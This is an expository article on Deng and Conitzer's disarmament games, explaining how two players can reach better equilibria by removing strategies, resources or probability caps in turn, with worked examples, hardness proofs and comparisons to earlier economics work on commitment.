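# Disarmament games: Deng and Conitzer's model of commitment by removing options

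## What is a disarmament game, and why would players remove their own options?

A disarmament game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players take turns permanently giving up some of their own options, then play with whatever they have left. Deng and Conitzer introduced the model for two players in *Disarmament Games* (2017). In *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018), they studied players who give up resources, such as particular weapons, instead of strategies.

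Deng and Conitzer start from an old problem in international relations. Two rival countries might both be better off with fewer weapons, but neither wants to disarm first, because a country that scraps its weapons is open to attack if its rival keeps its own. So states usually disarm in carefully planned stages, Deng and Conitzer observe, to keep either side from ever being too exposed. Their other example is two companies that each hold patents that could seriously damage the other. These companies might reduce the danger through a series of legal agreements. In both cases, the process works only if there is a sequence of steps in which the side whose turn it is always does better by continuing than by stopping.

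### Games, equilibria and commitment

A payoff table lists each player's options and, for every combination of options, gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the result. Each option is a pure strategy, and choosing among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. One of a player's strategies strictly dominates another if it gives that player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

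An example from Ishii (2022), *Commitment games revisited*, shows how a player can gain by having fewer options. One player, Row, picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column: a | Column: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For Row, b strictly dominates a, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Column therefore expects b and responds with b, so each gets 1. Now suppose Row gives up b beforehand and Column sees this. Row can then only play a, Column's best response is a, and each gets 2. Row gains because removing b changes Column's choice.

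Economists call this Stackelberg commitment, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader binds itself to a strategy, and a follower picks the best reply. The leader can also bind itself to a mixed strategy, and von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that it then fares at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Most earlier work on commitment in computer science dealt with this case. A computer can quickly find the best mixed strategy to commit to in a two-player table, and security agencies have used such algorithms. Deng and Conitzer point out that a lone leader generally gains less by ruling out a few actions than by committing to a full mixed strategy. Ruling out actions becomes interesting when both players can do it, and can do it again after seeing what the other has done.

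When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium allows one player to deter the other with a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out, since nobody tests the threat in equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats that a player would refuse to carry out, because it must remain an equilibrium from every point of the game, including points the players never reach.

### An extended prisoner's dilemma

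Deng and Conitzer illustrate their idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. They add a third option, Painful, which is bad for nearly everyone.

| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect | Column: Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Row: Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row: Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

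Defect strictly dominates Cooperate and Painful for each player. If the opponent cooperates, Defect yields 4, Cooperate 3 and Painful 0. In the same order, the payoffs are 1, 0 and 0.5 if the opponent defects, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 if the opponent plays Painful. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, with payoffs (1, 1). A mediator who privately recommended a move to each player could not improve on this, because no player would follow advice to use a dominated option.

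Commitment by one player does not help either. Column's best reply is Defect whatever strategy Row commits to, pure or mixed. Row then gets 0 from Cooperate, 0.5 from Painful and 1 from Defect, so as leader it can do no better than the (1, 1) outcome it already had.

Suppose instead that the players take turns. Row removes Defect, and then Column removes Defect. The table below gives the equilibrium at each point if the players stop there and play.

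| Removals so far | Row can play | Column can play | Equilibrium (Row, Column) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate, Defect, Painful | Cooperate, Defect, Painful | Defect, Defect | 1, 1 |
| Row has removed Defect | Cooperate, Painful | Cooperate, Defect, Painful | Painful, Defect | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both have removed Defect | Cooperate, Painful | Cooperate, Painful | Cooperate, Cooperate | 3, 3 |

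Row's removal of Defect would halve both players' payoffs if they stopped there. Row removes it anyway, because Column can then either keep Defect and get 0.5 or remove it and get 3. Defect would give Column 4 against Cooperate, but Row would not cooperate while Column still has Defect, since Row gets 0.5 from Painful against Defect and nothing from Cooperate. Once Column has also removed Defect, Cooperate dominates Painful for both players, and they end at (3, 3).

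The players can reach cooperation only because the game includes Painful, an option no sensible player would use in the original game. If Row gave up Painful along with Defect, Column could defect without facing retaliation and get 4. Row therefore has to remove Defect but keep Painful, so that defecting is unprofitable for Column. Without Painful, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where removing whole options never leads to cooperation.

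The punishment in the middle row is also credible. In the game that remains after Row's removal, the equilibrium payoff is (0.5, 0.5), and Row plays Painful because it is the best reply to Defect. The path to (3, 3) is therefore subgame-perfect, even though the 2017 paper requires only a Nash equilibrium.

Deng and Conitzer acknowledge in their second paper that a disarmament game always has a bad equilibrium, in which nobody disarms. They think it reasonable to expect players to settle on a better one if they can find it. In the extended prisoner's dilemma, the case for (3, 3) is stronger because the bad equilibrium, though a Nash equilibrium, is not subgame perfect. It holds only if Column would refuse to remove Defect after Row had done so, accepting 0.5 instead of 3.

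### The rules of the model

The general definition starts from any two-player game with a finite payoff table. Call the players 0 and 1, and write S₀ and S₁ for their sets of pure strategies. The disarmament stage moves through states of the form [T₀, T₁, b], where T₀ and T₁ are the strategies that each player still has and b is the player whose turn it is. It begins at [S₀, S₁, 0], with nothing removed and player 0 to move. The player whose turn it is has two kinds of move:

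- A removal. The player chooses a smaller, non-empty set of strategies to keep. If player 0 keeps X₀, the state changes from [T₀, T₁, 0] to [X₀, T₁, 1], and the turn passes.
- Play. The disarmament stage ends, and both players choose at the same moment from the strategies they have left, T₀ and T₁. The original table fixes their payoffs.

With the strategies shortened to their initials, the path in the example goes from [CDP, CDP, 0] to [CP, CDP, 1] to [CP, CP, 0], where Row chooses Play.

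In the two-player game, a player cannot pass without choosing Play, so a player who wants the disarmament stage to continue must remove a strategy. The stage must eventually end, because each removal leaves a player with fewer strategies and each player must keep at least one. If the players start with m and n strategies, they can make at most m + n − 2 removals, or four in the extended prisoner's dilemma.

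A player's strategy in this larger game is a complete plan that specifies a move for every state in which that player might have to act, and a pure or mixed strategy for every game that might remain. Deng and Conitzer let players randomise in the final game but not while they disarm. The disarmament path, the sequence of removals that happens if nobody deviates, involves only a small part of this plan.

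The model assumes that both players know the payoffs, that each sees every removal before making the next move, and that no removal can be undone. Removing a strategy does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Payoffs depend only on the strategies finally played, with no penalty for time spent partly disarmed. Under these assumptions, the players don't need an outside power to enforce the deal, which arms agreements often lack. Each removal is permanent, and a player makes the next one only out of self-interest. Deng and Conitzer list hidden or poorly observed disarmament, and the option to re-arm at some loss in payoff, as extensions that would bring the model closer to reality.

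### Reachable outcomes and the search for a path

Deng and Conitzer ask which outcomes players can reach through disarmament, and how much computation it takes to find the path. They state the second question as a yes-or-no problem called DISARM: given a game and a target outcome, does the disarmament game have a Nash equilibrium that ends in that outcome? A variant, K-DISARM, also limits the path to K steps.

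A reader can find the path by hand in the extended prisoner's dilemma, but the search grows very fast as strategies are added. Three strategies per player allow 7 non-empty sets on each side, which gives up to 98 states when we also count whose turn it is. Twenty strategies per player allow more than two trillion states.

A problem with a large number of states can still be easy, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them. Computer scientists therefore classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem counts as easy, and belongs to the class P, if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, however hard it was to find. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, uses the example of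 scheduling, where a timetable may be difficult to construct but is quick to check.

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. As of late November 2026, nobody had found such a method or proved that none exists, though most researchers believe that none does. This question, known as P versus NP, dates from 1971.

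DISARM belongs to NP because a path is short and easy to check. It is enough to visit each state on the path and test whether the player to move could do better by breaking off. Finding a path is harder, and Deng and Conitzer proved that DISARM is NP-complete when players must give up whole strategies. This result concerns the worst cases among large games and does not rule out solving small or well-structured ones. If players can instead lower a strategy's probability gradually, a folk theorem holds, so they can reach every feasible pair of payoffs above what each could guarantee alone.

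### Economists had been there before

Economists had spent more than a decade studying players who restrict their own choices when Deng and Conitzer wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first paper on the topic. It may have been the first in computer science. The economists built on Thomas Schelling's work on commitment from around 1960, which included the example of armies that burn the bridges behind them. Neither of the two disarmament papers cites these later economics studies.

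In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) study games in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, such as a tax rate. The players first narrow their ranges simultaneously, then each picks a number from the range they kept. The outcomes they can sustain this way include all Nash equilibria of the original game and the outcomes in which one player leads and the other follows. Most of these outcomes are inefficient, meaning some other outcome would suit both players better. The paper also finds that players who narrow their ranges over many rounds can sustain exactly the same outcomes as players who do so once, which seems to count against disarmament in stages. The published version, *Bilateral commitment* (2009), makes this one of its main findings.

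Bade and colleagues' result is consistent with Deng and Conitzer's because the proof needs payoffs that rise to a single peak and then fall as a player's own number increases, and Bade and colleagues state that their theory does not cover finite games with mixed strategies. In finite games, the number of rounds can matter a great deal. Ishii describes a game with five options per player, a to e, and a single equilibrium with payoffs of (1, 1). With one round of simultaneous removals, and without randomising over what to remove, the players can reach at most (2, 2). With four rounds, Row drops e, then Column drops d and e, then Row drops c and d, and finally Column drops b and c. The payoffs if play stopped after each removal would be (2, 2), (3, 4), (6, 5) and (9, 10), in that order. Each removal benefits both players immediately, whereas Row's first step in the extended prisoner's dilemma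 benefits Row only if Column follows.

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, introduced the one-round model for finite games and worked out exactly which payoffs its equilibria can produce. Rohan Dutta's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), added repeated rounds. In it, players shrink their sets of choices step by step before they play, which is the central idea of a disarmament game, five years before Deng and Conitzer's model.

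The closest precursor is an example in Dutta and Ishii's 2013 working paper, *Coordinating by Not Committing*. Each player has three options, and the only equilibrium is worth (1, 1). A single leader can do no better. Player 1 gives up one option, then player 2 gives up another, which leaves (3, 3) as the only equilibrium. Player 1 has to go first, because if player 2 did, player 1 could commit to the option it was supposed to give up and get 7. Dutta and Ishii describe such sequences as gradual concessions, each of which makes the next one safe.

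Dutta and Ishii's model differs from a disarmament game in several rules. Both players move at once in each round, each removal slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, and a player may give up the right to remove any more options. The rounds end when no player who can still remove an option wants to. *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (Dutta and Ishii, 2016) reports that under these rules the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium outcome in two classes of games. One class contains pure coordination games, in which the players rank all outcomes alike. The other includes the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating, but a player who expects the other to back out prefers the safe option.

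Being able to remove options can also hurt the players. Dutta and Ishii construct a game whose only equilibrium gives each player 8, but in which simultaneous removals can leave both with 6. Each player removes its best option because it expects the other to do the same. Under Deng and Conitzer's rules, the first player could choose Play and get 8, but this outcome is certain only under subgame perfection. A Nash equilibrium can still leave both players with 6 if the second player threatens a reply that would leave the first with 4.

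| Model | How players remove options | Equilibrium concept | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bade and colleagues | At the same time, in one or more rounds, by narrowing a range of numbers | Subgame-perfect | Which outcomes can players sustain, and do they improve on the original equilibria? |
| Renou | At the same time, in one round | Subgame-perfect | Which payoffs can result? |
| Dutta and Ishii | At the same time, in as many rounds as the players want, at a small cost | Subgame-perfect, without randomising over removals | When is the efficient outcome the only one? |
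| Deng and Conitzer | In turn, until somebody chooses Play | Nash in 2017, both concepts in 2018 | Can players reach a given outcome, and how hard is the path to find? |

The claim to be first is therefore too strong for repeated removal, and even the jump from (1, 1) to (3, 3) had already appeared in print. The last column shows how Deng and Conitzer differ from the earlier work. The economists wanted to predict what players with this power would do, while Deng and Conitzer start with a desirable outcome and look for a safe way to reach it, much as a negotiator would.

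## What can be reached when an option must be given up whole?

Players will follow a disarmament path only if stopping early never pays. Checking this would seem to require a prediction of what happens in every game where they might stop. Deng and Conitzer avoid such predictions by using the security level, which is the highest payoff a player can guarantee in the remaining game whatever the other player does. If player 0 still has the strategies T₀ and player 1 still has T₁, player 0's security level is

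sec₀(T₀, T₁) = max over p of ( min over q of u₀(p, q) ),

where p is a mixed strategy over T₀, q is a mixed strategy over T₁ and u₀ is player 0's expected payoff. For each p, player 0 works out which q would hurt most, then picks the p with the best worst case. Player 1's security level has the same form with the roles swapped.

### A test for disarmament paths

A path leads to a target outcome in some Nash equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

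- At every state on the path, the player to move has a security level no higher than its payoff in the target outcome.
- The target outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains at the end.

Both conditions are necessary. If the player to move has a security level above the promised payoff, that player can do better by choosing Play and using the strategy that guarantees the security level. If the target is not an equilibrium of the final game, some player will deviate from it.

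To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Deng and Conitzer construct an equilibrium in which each player follows the path as long as the other does. If one player leaves the path, the other ends the disarmament stage at the first opportunity and plays whatever keeps the deviator's payoff lowest. This punishment holds the deviator to its security level in the remaining game, by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. A deviator who chooses Play therefore gets no more than it would have by following the path. A deviator who instead removes the wrong strategies has fewer left, so its security level cannot rise. A player gains nothing from either deviation, so in equilibrium neither has to punish the other.

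When a player removes a strategy, their own security level cannot rise, because they have fewer strategies to choose from, and their opponent's cannot fall, because the opponent faces fewer possible punishments. Disarming can therefore make the opponent more willing to stop. A workable path removes the strategies that would tempt players away from the target and keeps the punishing strategies until they are no longer needed. In the extended prisoner's dilemma, the security level of the player to move is 0.5, then 0.5, then 0.1, each far below the promised payoff of 3.

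### The ordinary prisoner's dilemma

Without the option Painful, the test fails.

| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player starts with a security level of 1, which Defect guarantees. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only once both players have given up Defect, so one of them has to give it up first. If Row does, Row can then only cooperate, and Column's security level rises from 1 to 4. Since 4 is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, Column chooses Play and defects. Row would end up with 0, less than the 1 it could guarantee at the start, so it never makes the first removal. The only outcome that passes the test is the original one, (1, 1).

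The same game shows why the test needs its second condition. Deng and Conitzer added this condition to the lemma in 2018, although the proofs in their 2017 paper already relied on it. On the path where Row chooses Play immediately, with (3, 3) as the target, the first condition holds because Row's security level of 1 is below 3. But nobody has removed anything, so both players would defect.

### How hard the search is

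Checking a given path is quick because linear programming, a fast optimisation method, gives the security level at each state. Finding the path is also easy with at most two removals, because each player has only one turn to remove strategies. There is then essentially one path to check, on which both players drop everything that would tempt them away from the target. With three removals, one player has two turns and must decide what to give up first, and Deng and Conitzer prove that this makes the problem NP-complete.

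Deng and Conitzer's proof translates a known hard problem about graphs into a disarmament game. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of exactly half its vertices is NP-complete. For a graph with n vertices, they build a game in which Row can play any vertex or a special strategy ⋆, and Column can play any vertex, any edge or ⋆. The target is for both to play ⋆.

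| | Column: ⋆ | Column: vertex w | Column: edge e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: ⋆** | 1 − 2/n, 1 − 2/n | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row: vertex v** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 (or 0, 0 if v = w) | 0, 1 (or 0, 0 if v is an end of e) |

If the other player plays ⋆, Row would rather play a vertex and Column would rather play an edge, since each would then get 2. Row therefore has to give up all its vertices and Column all its edges. Until Row gives up its vertices, it can also use them to punish Column for playing an edge.

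In a ring of four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, with edges 12, 23, 34 and 41, the target is worth 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 to each player. The following path reaches it.

| Latest removal | Next to move | Security level | What holds it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Row | 0 | Column can play any edge |
| Row removes 2 and 4 | Column | 1/2 | Row can play 1 or 3 with equal probability |
| Column removes all edges | Row | 1/2 | Column can play 1 or 3 with equal probability |
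| Row removes 1 and 3 | Column | 1/2 | Row has only ⋆, and Column's best reply is ⋆ |

Row's first choice is the one that matters. Vertices 1 and 3 form a cover, and each edge has exactly one end among them, so Row's even mix of the two hits any edge Column plays half the time. Column therefore gets 1/2 on average. If Row had kept the neighbours 1 and 2 instead, Column would stop, because neither vertex touches edge 34 and Column could play that edge to be sure of at least 1.

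Row can also keep too many vertices. If it keeps 1, 2 and 3, Column is still willing to give up its edges, but Row can then mix its three vertices evenly and get at least 2/3 whatever Column plays. That is more than 1/2, so Row would stop removing options. Row must therefore keep enough vertices to punish Column for playing any edge, but no more than half of them. In general, a path with three removals exists exactly when the graph has a cover of half its vertices. This is easy to check for a ring of four vertices, but in a graph with 100 vertices there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose half of them.

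With more rounds, the players could avoid this obstacle by taking turns. Row could drop a few vertices, then Column could drop some edges, and so on, so that Row's remaining vertices would need to cover only the edges Column still had. Deng and Conitzer therefore modify the game so that every successful path requires a balanced cover of all the edges at some point. This proves that DISARM is NP-complete even without a limit on the number of rounds. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) proved that deciding whether some set of removals is a safe improvement for the players is also NP-complete.

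This is a worst-case result, so the games that real negotiators face may be easier. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes the general point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the problems people care about. Deng and Conitzer wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard optimisation software accepts, and left the design of practical algorithms to future work.

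### Giving up weapons instead of strategies

A country can scrap its bombers, but it can hardly scrap one plan that combines bombers and submarines while keeping every other plan for both. In their second paper, Deng and Conitzer therefore let players remove resources. In a multi-resource game, each player has a set of resources, and a strategy is any selection of them to use. A player with ten weapons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, including using nothing. Scrapping one weapon eliminates the half of these strategies that use it. No removal can eliminate the strategy of using nothing.

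Payoffs simply add up. Each resource s has a value v₀(s) for player 0 and v₁(s) for player 1, and a player's payoff is the sum of its values for all the resources that either side uses:

u_b(S₀, S₁) = sum of v_b(s) over every s in S₀ or S₁.

The model ignores interactions between real weapons, such as an air defence making a bomber less useful. This simplification does not weaken the hardness results, because a richer model that includes these simple games is at least as hard.

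These games are easy to analyse because payoffs are additive. In a Nash equilibrium, each player uses every resource that benefits it and none that harms it, and may or may not use those that don't affect its own payoff. A player's security level is the total value of its own beneficial resources minus the damage it would suffer if the opponent used every resource that harms it.

In Deng and Conitzer's example, both players have two resources, x and y. Using x gives the user 1 and the opponent −2. Using y gives the user 0 and the opponent −2. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use x alone, which leaves each with 1 − 2 = −1. Both would prefer that nobody used anything, for a payoff of 0. They can get there in three removals:

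1. Player 0 removes x. If player 1 stopped now, it would gain 1 from its own x, but player 0 could reply with y. Player 1's security level is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, which is below 0, so it continues.
2. Player 1 removes both x and y. Player 0 now has only y, which is worth nothing to it, and its security level is 0. It gains nothing by stopping.
3. Player 0 removes y, and neither player has anything left.

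The order matters because x is the temptation and y is the deterrent. If player 0 gave up both at once, player 1 would have a security level of 1 and would keep its x. Whoever gives up x first must keep y until the other player has also given up x. Player 0's final removal of y is not strictly needed for the equilibrium, since player 0 is indifferent to using y once player 1 is disarmed, but it means player 1 doesn't have to rely on that indifference.

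The first step lowers player 0's security level from −3 to −4, because player 0 has lost x and still faces both of player 1's weapons. The test allows this because it does not use the security level of a player who is not about to move. Player 0 is protected because player 1 would lose by stopping, but this works only if player 1 expects the retaliation.

### Empty threats

The path test assumes that a player who sees the other leave the path will punish as severely as possible, even if doing so lowers the punisher's own payoff. Nash equilibrium permits this. In the example above, the threat is credible because player 0 loses nothing by using y.

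Now suppose that using y lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1. Security levels do not change, because they do not depend on the punisher's payoff, and the same three removals still form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 ended the disarmament stage after the first step, player 0 would lose 0.1 by retaliating and gain nothing, so it would not retaliate. Player 1 could then keep its x and get 1.

Subgame perfection excludes such threats, but it is awkward to check in general payoff tables, where even computing a single Nash equilibrium can be hard. In a multi-resource game, the equilibria depend only on whether each resource helps or harms its owner. Deng and Conitzer can therefore replace the security level with the SLAP, short for the security level against a self-preserving player. A player's SLAP is the sum of three parts:

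- the value of its own beneficial resources
- the effect on it, good or bad, of every resource that benefits the opponent
- the damage from the opponent's resources that cost the opponent nothing to use.

The SLAP excludes resources that harm their owner, because a self-preserving opponent would not use them. It counts resources that benefit both sides in full, because the opponent would not withhold them merely to punish. The test for a path is otherwise the same, but uses the SLAP instead of the security level. The table applies both tests to the example path, where the target is worth 0.

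| Player 0 has | Player 1 has | Next to move | Security level | SLAP if y is free | SLAP if y costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | Player 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| y | x, y | Player 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| y | nothing | Player 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | Player 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cost of 0.1, the path fails at the second state, where player 1's SLAP of 1 exceeds the payoff of 0 that the path leads to, and no other path can replace it. A costly y is useless as a threat, so x is the only resource that matters and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the cost is irrelevant, since even one millionth would lower the best outcome under subgame perfection from 0 back to −1.

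This makes subgame perfection a demanding standard. A country might retaliate out of anger or to protect its reputation even when retaliating harms it, but the model accounts for these motives only if the payoffs include them. Still, a disarmament plan is more fragile if it depends on retaliation that harms the retaliating country, and comparing the two tests shows which plans have this weakness.

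### Sums, batches and hard schedules

With resources, as with strategies, the hard problem is deciding whether a chosen outcome can be reached. Deng and Conitzer show that under Nash equilibrium this is easy with at most two removals but weakly NP-complete with three, meaning that it is hard only when the numbers in the game can be very large.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. A small example shows how the game encodes this problem, though it omits some tiny adjustments that Deng and Conitzer need to make the proof exact. Player 0 has three weapons of sizes 3, 5 and 6. Each benefits player 0 by its size and harms player 1 by the same amount. Player 0 also has a deterrent that harms player 1 by 8 and doesn't affect player 0. Player 1 has one large weapon of size 14 and a deterrent that harms player 0 by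 6 and doesn't affect player 1. The target is again that nobody uses anything.

Let r be the total size of the weapons that player 0 gives up first. Player 1 can then guarantee itself 14 from its own weapon, minus 8 for the deterrent and minus 14 − r for the weapons player 0 still has, for a total of r − 8. Player 1 will continue only if r is at most 8. It then gives up its large weapon and keeps its deterrent. Player 0 can now guarantee itself 14 − r from its remaining weapons, minus 6 for the deterrent, for a total of 8 − r. It will continue only if r is at least 8. Player 0 must therefore give up exactly 8, which it can do with the weapons of sizes 3 and 5. If the deterrents were worth 10 and 4 instead, player 0 would have to give up exactly 10. No combination of 3, 5 and 6 makes 10, so the players could not disarm in three removals.

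A computer can solve subset-sum by taking the numbers one at a time and recording every total it can make so far. This is quick when the totals are in the thousands but impractical when they have hundreds of digits. Deng and Conitzer give a similar method for resource disarmament with a fixed limit on the number of removals. The three-removal problem is therefore manageable if the weapons' values are small whole numbers.

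Without a limit on the number of removals, the problem is strongly NP-complete, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal totals. Suppose player 0 has six weapons of sizes 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, plus a deterrent that lowers player 1's payoff by 20 without lowering player 0's own, and player 1 has two weapons of size 20. If player 0 gives up more than 20 at once, player 1 does better by stopping. If player 0 gives up less than 20 and player 1 responds by scrapping a weapon, player 0 does better by stopping. The two sides must therefore trade in batches of exactly 20. Player 0 gives up 8, 6 and 6, and player 1 gives up one weapon. Player 0 then gives up 7, 7 and 6, and player 1 gives up the other. With hundreds of weapons, finding equal batches can be extremely hard.

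Both hardness results hold under subgame perfection as well as Nash equilibrium. In these constructions, using a weapon never lowers its owner's payoff, so every threat is credible and the SLAP equals the security level. The problem is also hard when the target is the outcome with the highest total payoff. Every weapon does more harm than good overall, so that outcome is the one in which nobody uses a weapon, and a mediator who wanted the best result for both sides would face the same search. The search is hard because each weapon must be given up whole. If player 0 could give up part of a weapon, it could match each of player 1's concessions without searching for the right combination.

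## What changes when options can be given up a little at a time?

Players who can give up part of an option no longer have to find whole options that balance. In the earlier example with weapons of sizes 3, 5 and 6, disarmament failed when player 0 had to give up exactly 10 at once. If weapons are divisible, player 0 can scrap the weapon of size 6 and four-fifths of the weapon of size 5, and disarmament succeeds. Gradual removal also makes cooperation possible in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where removing whole strategies achieves nothing.

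### Caps on probabilities

In mixed disarmament, each strategy has a cap, the highest probability with which the player may use it. Every cap starts at 1. On each turn, the player whose turn it is either lowers at least one of their own caps or chooses Play. A player's caps must add up to at least 1, because otherwise no mixed strategy could satisfy them all. If the only strategies are Cooperate and Defect, a cap of 1/2 on Defect forces the player to cooperate at least half the time. A cap of 0 removes a strategy entirely.

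It is harder to picture a country promising to take an action with a probability of at most 70% than ruling the action out entirely. Deng and Conitzer suggest that a player could establish such a cap through reputation, if others observe its behaviour many times. A player could also tie the action to an unrelated random event such as the weather. If the player cannot take the action on cloudy days, and 30% of days are cloudy, the cap is 70%. The probability can also stand for a quantity, such as the share of a divisible stock that a player devotes to a course of action.

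The last reading suits disarmament best. A reputation takes time to build, which is a problem when a disarmament path needs a new cap at every turn, but a country can scrap a tenth of its missiles and show that it has done so. The mathematics applies to this case only if payoffs change in proportion to the stock, so that half the missiles do half the damage.

### The prisoner's dilemma in small steps

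The payoffs in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 if only one player defects. Let p be the cap on Row's Defect and q the cap on Column's. Defecting always pays, so both players will defect as often as their caps allow. Row's expected payoff is then

pq + 4p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)(1 − q) = 3 + p − 3q,

and Column's is 3 + q − 3p. A cut in a player's own cap costs that player a little and benefits the other three times as much. The table shows what happens if the players halve their caps in turn, with the payoffs they would get by stopping at each point.

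| Latest step | p | q | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| Row halves p | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Column |
| Column halves q | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | Row |
| Row halves p | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.75 | Column |
| Column halves q | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Row |
| Row halves p | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2.375 | 2.875 | Column |

The player about to move would get 1, 2.5, 2, 2.75, 2.5 and 2.875 by stopping. All are below 3, the payoff both players approach if they continue.

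Larger cuts can fail because the other player may do better by stopping. If Row first cut its cap from 1 to 1/4, Column could stop and get 3 + 1 − 3/4 = 3.25, which is more than the 3 it would get from cooperation. Column is willing to continue only if 3 + q − 3p is at most 3, so Row must not cut its cap below a third of Column's. The same limit applies to Column. Removing Defect outright would cut the cap to 0, which breaks this rule at the first step.

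### The last step

Each player's payoff rises with its own cap, so whoever is supposed to make the final cut does better by skipping it, which the table doesn't show. If both players know which cut is the last, nobody makes it. The cut before it then becomes the last, so nobody makes that one either, and so on back to the first. Cooperation fails in the same way when players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times.

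Deng and Conitzer solve this by adding a coin toss after every step. With probability δ, the coin ends the disarmament stage and the players play the game with their current caps. Otherwise they continue, so no player ever knows that its current step is the last. Suppose each step multiplies the player's cap by a factor k. Row, who moves first, is willing to continue if δ is at most 2/3. Column is willing to continue if

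1 / (3(1 − δ)) ≤ k < 1.

As δ approaches 0, the lower limit on k approaches 1/3, the limit from the previous example. A higher chance of stopping requires smaller cuts, because a player who disarms is less likely to see the other respond. The players can halve their caps each time as long as δ is at most 1/3. If they do this and δ is 10%, Row's expected payoff is about 2.43 and Column's is about 2.76. If δ is 1%, the expected payoffs are about 2.93 and 2.97.

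Deng and Conitzer use an infinite-length model to avoid carrying δ through every calculation. The players can disarm forever, and their payoffs are those of the game that their caps converge to. The only remaining requirement is that stopping never gives a player a higher payoff than the target. They prove that any equilibrium of this model is nearly an equilibrium of the game with coin tosses. For any ε above 0, no player can gain more than ε by deviating if δ is small enough.

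Economists had found a similar pattern 15 years earlier. In Lockwood and Thomas's *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), two players choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it, so a player can punish a partner only by refusing to add more. For that threat to work, some further cooperation must always lie ahead, so the level keeps rising without ever reaching its limit. Lockwood and Thomas give disarmament as one example, since complex weapons are difficult to rebuild, and suggest that Schelling may have been the first to make the point, in 1960.

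Their results are less optimistic than Deng and Conitzer's. If payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, the players always stop short of full cooperation, however patient they are. In one example, full cooperation is at level 1 and next period's payoffs count 0.8 times as much as this period's. The best path starts at 0.4 and approaches only 0.8. Near full cooperation, a further joint step brings almost no benefit, but a player still gains appreciably by holding back. The capped prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because its payoffs change linearly with the caps. When both players lower their caps by the same small amount, each gains twice that amount, however low the caps already are.

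### The folk theorem for strategies

Deng and Conitzer prove that the prisoner's dilemma result extends to every finite two-player game. If some pair of mixed strategies gives the players payoffs v₀ and v₁, each strictly above that player's security level in the original game, then the infinite-length game has a Nash equilibrium in which the caps converge to a game whose security levels are exactly v₀ and v₁. Since no equilibrium gives a player less than its security level, the players get at least v₀ and v₁.

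Game theorists had long known a folk theorem for indefinitely repeated games. In this version, players play the game only once, and gradual disarmament takes the place of repetition. The new theorem covers only two players and does not exclude empty threats. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) states that disarmament cannot resolve every social dilemma. That is true when options can only be removed whole, but it is hard to reconcile with this theorem when two players can use caps.

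The proof gives a method for finding the path. The players first choose target strategies that yield the payoffs they want. Each player then lowers its caps in a straight line from 1 towards the probabilities in its target strategy. At each turn, the player goes as far along this line as it can without raising the opponent's security level above the opponent's target payoff. Linear programming finds this point quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma with (3, 3) as the target, Row lowers its cap to 1/3, Column lowers its cap to 1/9, Row goes to 1/27, and so on. The player to move would get exactly 3 by stopping, so it gains nothing by stopping. The players can make continuing strictly better by disarming slightly more slowly.

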